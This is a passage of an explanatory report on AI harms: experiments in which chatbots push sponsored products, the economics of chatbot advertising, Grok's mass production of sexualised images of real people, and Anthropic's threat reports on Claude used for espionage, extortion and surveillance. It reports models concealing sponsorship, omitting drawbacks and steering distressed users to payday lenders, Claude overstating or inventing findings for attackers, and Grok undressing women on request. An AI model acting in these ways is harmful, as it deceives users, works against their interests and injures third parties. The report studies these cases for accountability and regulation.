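| The user asks for an unsponsored product | Bring up the sponsored one | Every model sometimes did, GPT-5.1 in up to 94% of trials |
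| The model describes both products | Lie about the sponsored one or praise it more | No false facts found, but Grok 4.1 Fast praised it more in about 95% of cases |
| The model suggests a sponsored product | Keep quiet about the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | Leave the drawback out | 21% on average |
| The model can do the task itself | Promote a sponsored service | All models did the task, but many added a promotion |
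| The sponsored service is likely to harm the user | Recommend it | Nine of ten models did so at least 60% of the time |

In the first situation, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the expensive flight in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models also inferred users' wealth from details such as their jobs, and on average recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

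Wu and colleagues also asked what moved the models, and fitted an equation to a version of the test that stated the user's wealth and the site's commission. In simplified form,

P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁),

where P is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, c₁ is that flight's price, c₀ is the cheaper flight's price, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The second term measures how much the extra cost would hurt this user, and the third is what the company would earn in commission. A large β means that a model takes account of the user's loss, and a large γ means that it responds to the company's gain. The term α is its tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of either.

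Most models had a high α, meaning they were generally willing to promote sponsors, and a noticeable β, meaning they did so less when the user was less able to afford it. Their γ was inconsistent, and the size of the commission often made little difference. One would expect this behaviour from a model that follows a hint from its deployer without trying to maximise the deployer's income. The self-interest in these tests belongs to the travel site, and the model acts on it.

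A model should arguably follow its deployer's instructions, as a shop assistant does, and a travel site may reasonably promote its partners. Models responded very differently to the hint, which shows that it left room for choice but not which choice is right. Failing to mention sponsorship is harder to defend, because it deprives the customer of a reason to be careful, and American law may treat it as deceptive.

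The objection fails altogether in the loan test, where a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short, very expensive loans. The model was instructed to promote them when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so following the instructions carefully meant leaving the lenders out, as Claude 4.5 Opus almost always did.

These experiments apply to deployers who put sponsors into the model's instructions. They don't show how ChatGPT handles its own ads, since OpenAI says it keeps those away from the answering model, but they do show why that separation matters. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for ads inside an answer. The model writes its text first, and an auction then places finished, labelled ads between the paragraphs. A platform can check such ads for false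 claims in advance, which it can't do if the model writes them while answering.

### The replication and the comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which the first study had also covered, and on ten open-weight models. Each experiment had 100 trials per model. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off.

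GPT-3.5 Turbo also responded to wealth far more than to commission. Raising a user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the model's rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by only a few points. The paper also reports that its α for this model, 0.81, closely matches the original value of 0.86, but the two equations use different variables, so the match means little.

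The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Both studies used another language model to judge what each reply recommended. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, the measured rates of sponsored recommendations were 47%, 65% and 71%. An early version of their software gave a rate of 4.7% because one judge's output was cut off before the verdict.

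They then added a sentence or two to the user's request. The table gives the share of trials in which the model still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Addition to the user's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
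| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

According to the title, the table is what works, but the most successful instruction also told the model to choose the cheapest flight. The sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so a model that obeyed could hardly recommend it. Asking only for the cheapest flight worked nearly as well with the open models, so the table may have added little. A traveller who cares about price can still use the instruction, but the experiment gives no reason to think a table would be enough for someone choosing a doctor or an insurance policy, where the best option is not simply the cheapest.

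The instruction to disregard sponsors is more encouraging because it works without naming a preferred option. But users still have to suspect that there are sponsors, and the models often don't mention them.

The models again promoted payday lenders in most trials, the two OpenAI models in all 200 and the open models in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a search for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against such loans would count as promotion. The researchers read 30 replies and concluded that fewer than 2% were miscounted this way, but that sample is too small to support the figure. Even if none of the 30 had been miscounted, the true share could have been close to 10%, though the models would still have promoted the lenders in most trials.

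Maier and colleagues conclude that only safety training would protect people from harmful products of this kind, and that clever instructions and price-comparison sites would not. They did not test their instructions on the loan questions, so this is an argument rather than a result, though a plausible one. A person who needs cash today is unlikely to ask for a neutral table, and comparing prices doesn't help much when even the cheapest payday loan is a bad one.

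### When advertising pays and who loses

Even honest and clearly labelled ads can change what users get for their money. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) work this out with a mathematical model of a company that has no competitors and offers several plans. Each plan has a quality q, an amount of advertising a between 0 and 1, and a price T. Quality costs the company money, since it means stronger models or higher limits on use. Advertising makes the service less useful, because users trust it less or tell it less about themselves. A user's benefit from a plan is

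θq(1 − δa) − T,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is how much that user values quality, and δ is the share of usefulness that a full load of ads destroys. The company's advertising income from the user is

λqa + r(a − a²/2).

The first part grows with quality, because a better chatbot learns more about what its user wants to buy. The strength of this effect is λ. The second part comes from showing ads at all, and its size depends on r.

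The company gains by showing a user slightly more advertising as long as

λq + r(1 − a) > (2θ − 1)δq.

The left side is the extra advertising income, and the right side is the subscription revenue the company loses. The right side contains 2θ − 1 rather than θ because making a cheap plan worse leaves people on expensive plans less tempted to switch to it, so the company can charge them more. For the half of users who value quality least, the right side is zero or negative, so a full load of ads is always profitable. The lost subscription revenue can exceed the advertising income for users who value quality most, in which case the company leaves the ads out.

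The same logic determines the outcome for users. With the values Ji and colleagues use for one of their charts (λ = 0.2, r = 0.15, δ = 0.6), the equations divide users into the following groups, from those who value quality least to those who value it most.

| Users | What they receive | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Many ads and no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Useful service with a full load of ads | Better off |
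| Next 18% | Fewer ads, but lower quality than before | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The same service without ads | Worse off, because the price rises |

Users on the most expensive plan see no ads, but they pay 5% to 8% more because the cheaper plans have become worse alternatives. Many of those in the second group would otherwise have had no useful service. Advertising therefore widens access in this model, and paying users bear part of the cost.

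Limiting advertising can help users, but not always. In one example from the paper, total consumer benefit is 0.032 without a limit, 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.049 when the company may use at most 78% of the full ad load. The moderate limit does best because it reduces the damage from ads while leaving enough income to pay for the cheaper plans. With other parameter values, tightening the limit slightly leaves users worse off. Legislators have so far focused more on who sees the ads, and a bill by Senator Edward Markey would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

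Nobody has fitted the model to real data, and its monopoly assumption matters because subscribers can move to Gemini or Claude if ChatGPT raises its price. The model also assumes that users know how much advertising harms the service when they choose a plan. That is reasonable for ads in a labelled box under an answer, but not for the hidden sponsorship in Wu and colleagues' tests, where users would keep paying for advice that was worse than they believed.

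### The providers' reply and how to test it

OpenAI's first defence is that advertising pays for free access. Advertising income is growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported sales at a rate of $1 billion a year in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported the finance chief's figure of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. These rates extrapolate a short period's sales to a full year, so a good shopping week inflates them.

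Divided among the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, $3 billion is about $2.50 per person per year, less than a third of the price of one month's Go subscription. The money helps pay for the free plan, but outsiders can't tell how much of the plan's cost it covers because OpenAI hasn't published what a free user costs. A better test would be whether free users get higher limits and better models as advertising income grows, and whether these improve more in countries with ads than in similar countries that don't have them yet.

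The second part is that a chatbot that betrayed its users would lose them and the revenue they bring. People do care about this. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and only 4% acceptable, and the most common worry was hidden influence. OpenAI reported in March 2026, less than seven weeks after its ads launched, that they had not affected its measures of trust.

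That result is reassuring about labelled ads, though OpenAI has not published the measures. It would be weak evidence about hidden bias, because users withdraw their trust only when they notice something wrong. Travel agents kept trusting SABRE's lists for years, and users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o in the A/B test. The danger may be greater with a chatbot than with a list of flights, because chatbots can persuade. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a review of 121 trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour.

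Wanting to keep users' trust may even give companies a reason to disclose less. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted the AI less when told that a product they had asked for was advertised. A company that relied heavily on measures of trust could conclude that it should make its ad labels smaller.

OpenAI could settle much of this by keeping a random group of free users without ads for a year, giving independent researchers access to both groups' answers, and having experts compare the advice without knowing which group it came from. If ads don't affect the answers, the two groups should get equally good recommendations at similar prices. The researchers would also need to compare models from before and after the ads launched, because a change in training would affect both groups alike.

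The claim that lost trust restrains OpenAI needs different evidence. Internal records could show whether the company has turned down a profitable kind of ad because it would have misled people, or kept one after learning that it was misleading.

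## Grok's image editing and the sexualised pictures of real people

Ads in a chatbot may work against the person using it, but Grok's image editor did what its users asked and harmed other people. Most of them were women who had posted an ordinary photo and had not asked for it to be edited. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk also controls the social network X, where anyone could call on Grok in a public thread. xAI is therefore the provider and X the deployer, though they share an owner.

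### From 29 December to 14 January

On 29 December 2025 X gave its users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users needed only short requests, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples. The feature relies on the same ordinary skill whether it puts a person in a winter coat or a bikini.

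Apps for undressing people in photos already existed, but users had to find one, save the victim's photo, upload it, and then find somewhere to post the result. On X, the photo, the editor and the audience were in the same place, and Grok's own account posted the picture. The uplift came mostly from this convenience. The New York Times (2026) reported that within a few days, Grok's output surpassed collections of sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI-made images) on other websites.

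X and xAI responded that users who made illegal content would face consequences. In a statement carried by Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it removed such material and acted against the accounts responsible. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on editing images to undress people.

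### How many pictures there were

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and The New York Times published estimates on 22 January of how many sexualised images Grok had made. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced on X, and extrapolated from it. The New York Times used two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand, as described in its article *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

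| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the estimate | 11 days from 29 December | Nine days |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of men, women and children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of all images | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from the newspaper's decision to leave out men and children. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost two million.

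CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, so the true share should be within a percentage point of 65%, and sampling error hardly affects its total. Classification is a bigger source of uncertainty. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and "sexualised" covers much more than nudity. A finished image also doesn't show what the original looked like or whether the person in it agreed. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised pictures, and the number made from a real person's photo without consent must be lower.

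The figure for children is much less certain because it is scaled up from only 101 images. The estimate is about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds, but from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the finding because 23,000 is the central estimate and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material. Even the lower end of the range would mean about 1,700 such pictures a day.

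### Whether it continued

A day after the restrictions of 14 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. xAI apparently did not restrict Grok's separate app at first, and the same article says that the app was reportedly still undressing real people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, had already linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

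Events later in the year are harder to establish. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, planned its own audit of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. By mid-October, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision on whether X had broken the law.

X also had a problem with undressing tools that did not depend on Grok. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, says X blocked its research into such material.

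### What the users wanted

A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected roughly 500 posts instructing Grok. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Some users made these requests in replies to women's self-portraits. Others coached one another on how to word their prompts and suggested changes to pictures Grok had already made.

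Sexual interest only partly explains this. A user who only wanted the picture could have made it privately, but a reply under a woman's own post shows it to her and her followers, so at least some users must have wanted her to see it. Indicator describes requests where the wish to degrade is plainer, such as putting a bikini on the body of a woman whom an immigration agent had just shot dead, and a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor.

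The people trading tips seem to have treated it more as a game. Someone who joins in for fun may not want the woman to suffer, but almost certainly realises that she might. A user who seeks that harm and one who merely accepts it can produce identical pictures. This is one reason why even an accurate count of images can't be turned into a count of malicious users.

### What the company wanted and knew

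xAI and X had ordinary commercial reasons to offer the editor. A feature that everyone talks about brings attention, people who try it spend more time on X, and some of them subscribe. In 2025 xAI had also given its image and video generator a "spicy" mode for sexual content. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok had relationship levels and "streaks" that unlocked special clothing and encouraged people to keep coming back. This resembles the tuning of other chatbots for approval and revenue.

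The spicy mode is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable, but weaker evidence for critics' claim that xAI wanted it. Sexual pictures of invented people or consenting adults are legal in many countries, and a company can sell them without wanting users to make sexual images of strangers. But if it then lets users edit photos of real people, it should expect some users to make those photos sexual.

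Three accounts of the company's conduct are possible, and different evidence bears on each.

The first is negligence, meaning that nobody foresaw the harm because they didn't look for it. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was heading for an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X's yearly risk reports to the European Commission never mentioned Grok. Both facts are consistent with negligence, but also with a decision not to find out about the harm. By December 2025 undressing apps were notorious, and Ofcom had already fined one such site for weak age checks, so a company was unlikely to overlook this misuse by accident.

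Knowing indifference, which the TASRA taxonomy of AI risks calls "willful indifference", requires proof that the company knew and carried on. X knew by 5 January, whatever it had understood in December, because Ofcom (2026) contacted it that day and demanded an explanation by 9 January. X replied in time and restricted the editor to subscribers on the day of the deadline, but they could still use it for five more days. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within three days of releasing the update that made it flatter users. A reliable filter may take longer to build than a new instruction, but X could have switched the editor off for everyone in the meantime.

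The third possibility is that the company set out to profit from the abuse. Critics point to the subscriber limit, which turned a free means of abuse into a paid one. But X may have meant the limit to reduce abuse, since subscribers are fewer and their payment details make them easier to trace. The limit probably reduced the number of pictures and also gave people who wanted them a reason to subscribe, so it can't show by itself which effect X intended. Internal records could help establish this by showing how many people subscribed between 9 and 14 January, whether anyone had forecast that number, and what managers said if somebody proposed turning the feature off.

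French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they could prove it, the harm would have been a deliberate means of making money, and the company would be more like the extortionist than the careless manufacturer. Lawsuits in the United States allege that xAI trained its model on child abuse material and left out "industry-standard guardrails".

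Vergnolle concludes that the guardrails "were not missing by accident". This seems right for the period after 5 January. For the week before, the public evidence doesn't show whether the company had decided to take the risk or had never considered it, and the claim that xAI or X wanted the abuse for its own profit remains unproven.

### The user's responsibility and the company's

X was right that its users were responsible, since they chose the victims, wrote the requests and could see the results. The argument that this clears the company relies on an analogy with photo-editing software. People have long used such software to make fake nudes, and few would blame its maker.

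The comparison with a traditional photo editor fails because xAI did so much of the work. A traditional editor needs a skilled user and runs on that person's computer, where its maker doesn't see how it is used. Grok received a request in words, made the picture on xAI's system, and published it from an account the company ran on a network with the same owner. The company could refuse at each of these steps.

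A man who uses Grok to undress a colleague in a photo is fully to blame for doing so, but that does not reduce any blame the company may bear for building a service that would do it for anyone. There is also a practical reason to hold the company responsible. At CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, no police force could have pursued more than a tiny fraction of the users, while one change by the company could stop most of them at once.

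In Britain, holding users responsible for illegal content would also have been harder than X's statement implied. When the images spread in January, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February. Because Grok's account posted the images, a user who had only asked for one may have had an arguable defence.

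### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know of it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site.

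The act was written around people who share things with each other, and chatbots fit it badly. In February Ofcom explained that a chatbot falls outside the act altogether if it meets all of these conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

The act only partly regulates even the chatbots it covers. If a chatbot creates a picture without searching the internet, the act generally applies only where the picture is pornographic or other users can see it. For a pornographic picture, the act requires an age check. It could therefore require the standalone Grok app to keep children from seeing a fake nude, but it did not require xAI to prevent the app from making one of a woman without her consent.

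Ofcom investigated X but said it could not investigate xAI over illegal images created in the standalone Grok app, even though the same model could make the same picture on X and in the app. It was considering whether to investigate the app's age checks. Privacy law covers some of the gap. In February, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both companies that covers Grok's development as well as its deployment.

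In the most recent update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside, for now, X's separate duties to children. Ofcom had found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes open age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed this fault, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom had reached no provisional decision after nine months on the matter that started the case, and promised another update before the end of the year.

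The process itself causes some of the delay, because Ofcom must gather evidence, issue provisional findings and hear the company's reply before it can decide. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety concedes that going to court for a blocking order is not particularly speedy, and suggests a new power to make a company act at once in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026). Such a power would have been useful in January 2026, when most of the damage happened within two weeks. Griffiths says it would need limits, because it would also let a regulator restrict a service before proving that the service had broken the law.

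### Bans abroad and the Commission's inquiry

Other governments acted faster by banning Grok outright. Several did so in January, with Indonesia and Malaysia among the first. A ban protects people quickly, but it also takes the chatbot away from those who use it for harmless tasks such as translation. India and California's attorney general opened investigations.

The European Commission opened its inquiry on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle examined X's three yearly reports under that law. One rates the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item", and the reports treat the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks. None of the reports assesses Grok, which xAI offers in three versions. Vergnolle argues that X should have included all three because each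 is either part of X or closely enough related to X to be covered.

The inquiry was still undecided in early December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. That is a fair complaint about X, but the Act can do little about an undressing app that isn't attached to a social network and has too few users to count as a very large platform.

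### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU added such a law in July 2026, and it began to apply on 2 December. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit certain systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Almost any good image generator can produce such material, so legislators could not ban every system capable of it. Whether a system is prohibited therefore depends on what kind of system it is and who is using it.

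| Who | What the ban prohibits | What remains lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an app intended for such images | Offering it at all | An app for intimate images that reliably establishes the depicted person's consent |
| Provider of a multi-purpose system | Offering it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate | Offering it with safeguards that reliably prevent the images, and correcting misuse |
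| Deployer | Using any system for the purpose of making such images | Other uses, and accidental results |

Consent makes no difference for child abuse material, though the law makes room for police work and for testing whether a system complies.

The decisive question for a single-purpose app is what it is for. With a multi-purpose system, a regulator has to show that people could repeatedly get the images without "significant technical modification", and that the provider had not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. The regulation's examples of such steps include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive accounts. The steps must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The regulator does not need to prove that the provider wanted the images, knew about them or made money from them, so it would not have to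 establish xAI's motive, which is very hard to do.

The ban doesn't apply to what Grok did in January, but that month is a good test case for it. Users needed only a few words, and no modification of Grok, to get intimate images of real people, so this ability would count as reproducible wherever the editor produced such images reliably. Limiting the editor to subscribers would probably have failed as a safeguard, because fewer people could ask for an image but each was as likely as before to get one.

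Many of the January pictures would nevertheless fall outside the ban. It covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, and its preamble excludes realistic partial nudity that shows neither. An ordinary bikini picture of an adult, the request that made Grok notorious, would often be permitted, even if it was humiliating. The narrow scope protects swimwear shops that let customers try on clothes virtually, and it helps the law survive a free-speech challenge, but victims of the permitted pictures would have to rely on national laws about privacy, dignity or a person's right to their own image.

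The ban also leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, because the AI Act does not count them as deployers. Making a fake nude from a neighbour's photo at home is therefore a matter for national criminal law, and the ban mostly concerns companies.

Open-weight models were contentious from the start. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that the ban should apply only to providers that neither build in adequate safeguards nor correct misuse, and warned of side effects on open-source AI. The final text largely follows this, and under it the corrections that are reasonable depend partly on how a provider releases its system. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing app. They searched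 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 in or associated with deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 members had pages on gateway sites.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). For a system embedded in a very large platform, the Commission enforces the ban and is to start from the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. X's assessments have so far left out Grok, so the Commission may have to settle its older dispute with X before it can make much use of them.

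The standard for an adequate safeguard is still unsettled. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta, on the day the ban took effect, how they keep undressing apps from spreading on their services.

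NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU a day later. One day is too short to judge a law, but Shultz and colleagues note that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside Europe. Regulators can easily prove what these sites are for but struggle to fine their owners. A company like xAI is easier to fine because it has European customers and revenue to lose, but the regulator has to argue about foreseeability and safeguards.

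## Claude in the hands of spies, criminals and propagandists

Researchers could count Grok's pictures because it posted them in public. Spies and extortionists use AI from private accounts, so most of what the public knows about this use comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports describing accounts they have banned and what the people behind them were trying to do.

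### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

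The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on tasks of searching, testing, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from finding a weakness to using it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic inferred the share from the pace and volume of requests, which at times came several per second. It can't be a simple share of time, because the person in the example accounts for only about 4% of the total time at the midpoints of both ranges. It also doesn't measure importance, since choosing a victim may take a minute but determines everything that follows.

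Claude also made some of the work harder. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. The novelty was that an AI coordinated them with so little supervision. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal who used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. That criminal directed the work much more closely.

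### How a threat report analyses a case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven harm areas: hacking ("cyber operations"), influence operations such as covert propaganda, surveillance, fraud, the misuse of biology, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, in which rival companies collect Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its restricted Mythos models.

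Cases usually begin when Anthropic's own monitoring flags an account and investigators follow it up, but some start with a tip. OpenAI's warning about a user who kept returning to its platform led Anthropic to a propaganda account in Kenya. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to another in the Central African Republic.

To work out who is behind an account, investigators look at language, location, technical traces, targets and published research, and they can also read what the user typed. Three Iranian propagandists hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. Other attributions are less certain, and Anthropic states its confidence in some of them. For example, it has only low confidence that a person who tried to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese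 state security rather than part of it.

The harm area depends on what someone used the AI for, regardless of motive. A spy, a thief and a political activist who all break into computers therefore come under cyber operations. The biological cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that they intended harm.

Investigators then estimate uplift. Anthropic describes it both as a boost in capability and as the additional harm that AI caused, which are not quite the same, since an attacker can become much faster without doing much more damage. The company considers three aspects:

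- Speed is how quickly the actor works. One group of thieves needed only hours to get from first access to bulk theft.
- Scale is how many victims or tasks the actor can handle at once. Single operators dealt with dozens of victims in parallel.
- Depth is, roughly, how far the actor gets with each one. A spy spent several days working out the design of a stolen drone vision system.

These figures describe what people achieved with AI. Measuring uplift would also require knowing what the same people would have achieved without it, and a threat report has no such comparison. Anthropic relies instead on the informed opinion of its investigators, who judged that such campaigns would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier. Anthropic doesn't always judge the help to be large. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older Claude models about experiments on bird flu, and Anthropic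 considered the help limited and mostly clerical.

### Four actors and what they wanted

The table compares four cases from the September report.

| Actor | Aim | Targets | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked spy | Intelligence on Ukraine and military drones | More than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone makers | Automated much of the operation, from researching targets to sorting stolen mail | Took mail from at least eight organisations, and drone software |
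| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | Money | Any organisation with an exposed weakness | Looked for ways in, explored systems and extracted data | Took data from thousands of organisations and demanded ransoms |
| Political hacktivist | Exposing people in a political movement | 42 organisations, including European parties, media outlets and think tanks | Helped one person find weaknesses and build tools | Got into at least 14 and published a searchable database of people |
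| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Surveillance of the population | About 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks | Designed and wrote the software | The platform remained in use after the ban |

Anthropic's attribution of the spy matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence. AI agents revised the spy's malicious programs whenever security software began to recognise them. Defenders used to slow such groups down by forcing them to rebuild their tools, but rebuilding now takes much less work. The spy also went beyond Ukraine, taking more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

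The data thieves stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published the data on a website to press the company to pay. Through another company, they reached the data of about 200 of its customers. One of the attackers also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. The attacker could apparently use the same skill to help a company for a fee and to threaten it.

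The hacktivist, a lone French speaker, took records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications that included data on minors. The hacktivist combined this with older stolen data, including national health identifiers, in a search engine with tens of millions of entries. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

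In Mali, one consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers to design a surveillance platform for an agency. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice traffic, and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes the dossiers. Banning the account ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the agency's own computers with other AI models.

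All four actors harmed people, but they differed in how much they wanted or needed the harm. The thieves' plan depended on threatening it. The hacktivist probably wanted the named people to suffer some consequence, perhaps sincerely believing that they deserved it or that the public had a right to know. A spy needs only the victims' secrets and would usually prefer that the victims never notice. The consultant may have wanted only a fee.

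The Malian agency's motive is the most open to dispute, because a government can give respectable reasons for tapping phones. Removing the check that the law requires is much harder to justify. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so whoever commissioned the platform could foresee how the services might use it. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view. By that standard, the hacktivist's cause would not excuse the attack, and national security would not automatically excuse the agency.

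### When skill no longer identifies the attacker

Anthropic concludes from its cyber cases that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It made an early version of this argument in its August 2025 report.

Investigators used to reason, roughly, that an attack with custom tools and many simultaneous victims needs a large, skilled team. Few organisations besides governments can pay for one, so they inferred that a government was probably responsible and that its motive was probably espionage. The hacktivist contradicts the first assumption, because one person ran a campaign that looked like the work of a team. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, a state-sponsored group used tools that anybody can download, so a lack of custom tools does not rule out a government either.

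Anthropic says that state groups now differ from criminals mainly in intent rather than sophistication. This may be true, but it doesn't help investigators much, because intent is usually what they are trying to find out. They are left to infer it from whom the attackers chose, what they took and what they did with it. The spy's interest in drones, the thieves' ransom demands and the hacktivist's search engine are all evidence of this kind.

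Evidence of an attacker's motive often arrives late. On the day of the theft, a stolen customer database looks much the same whether the thief plans to sell it, publish it or hand it to an intelligence service. Attackers can also fake evidence of their motive. A government that wants to embarrass a foreign party could publish the party's mail under the name of an invented activist group, and AI would make it easier to pass the group off as real.

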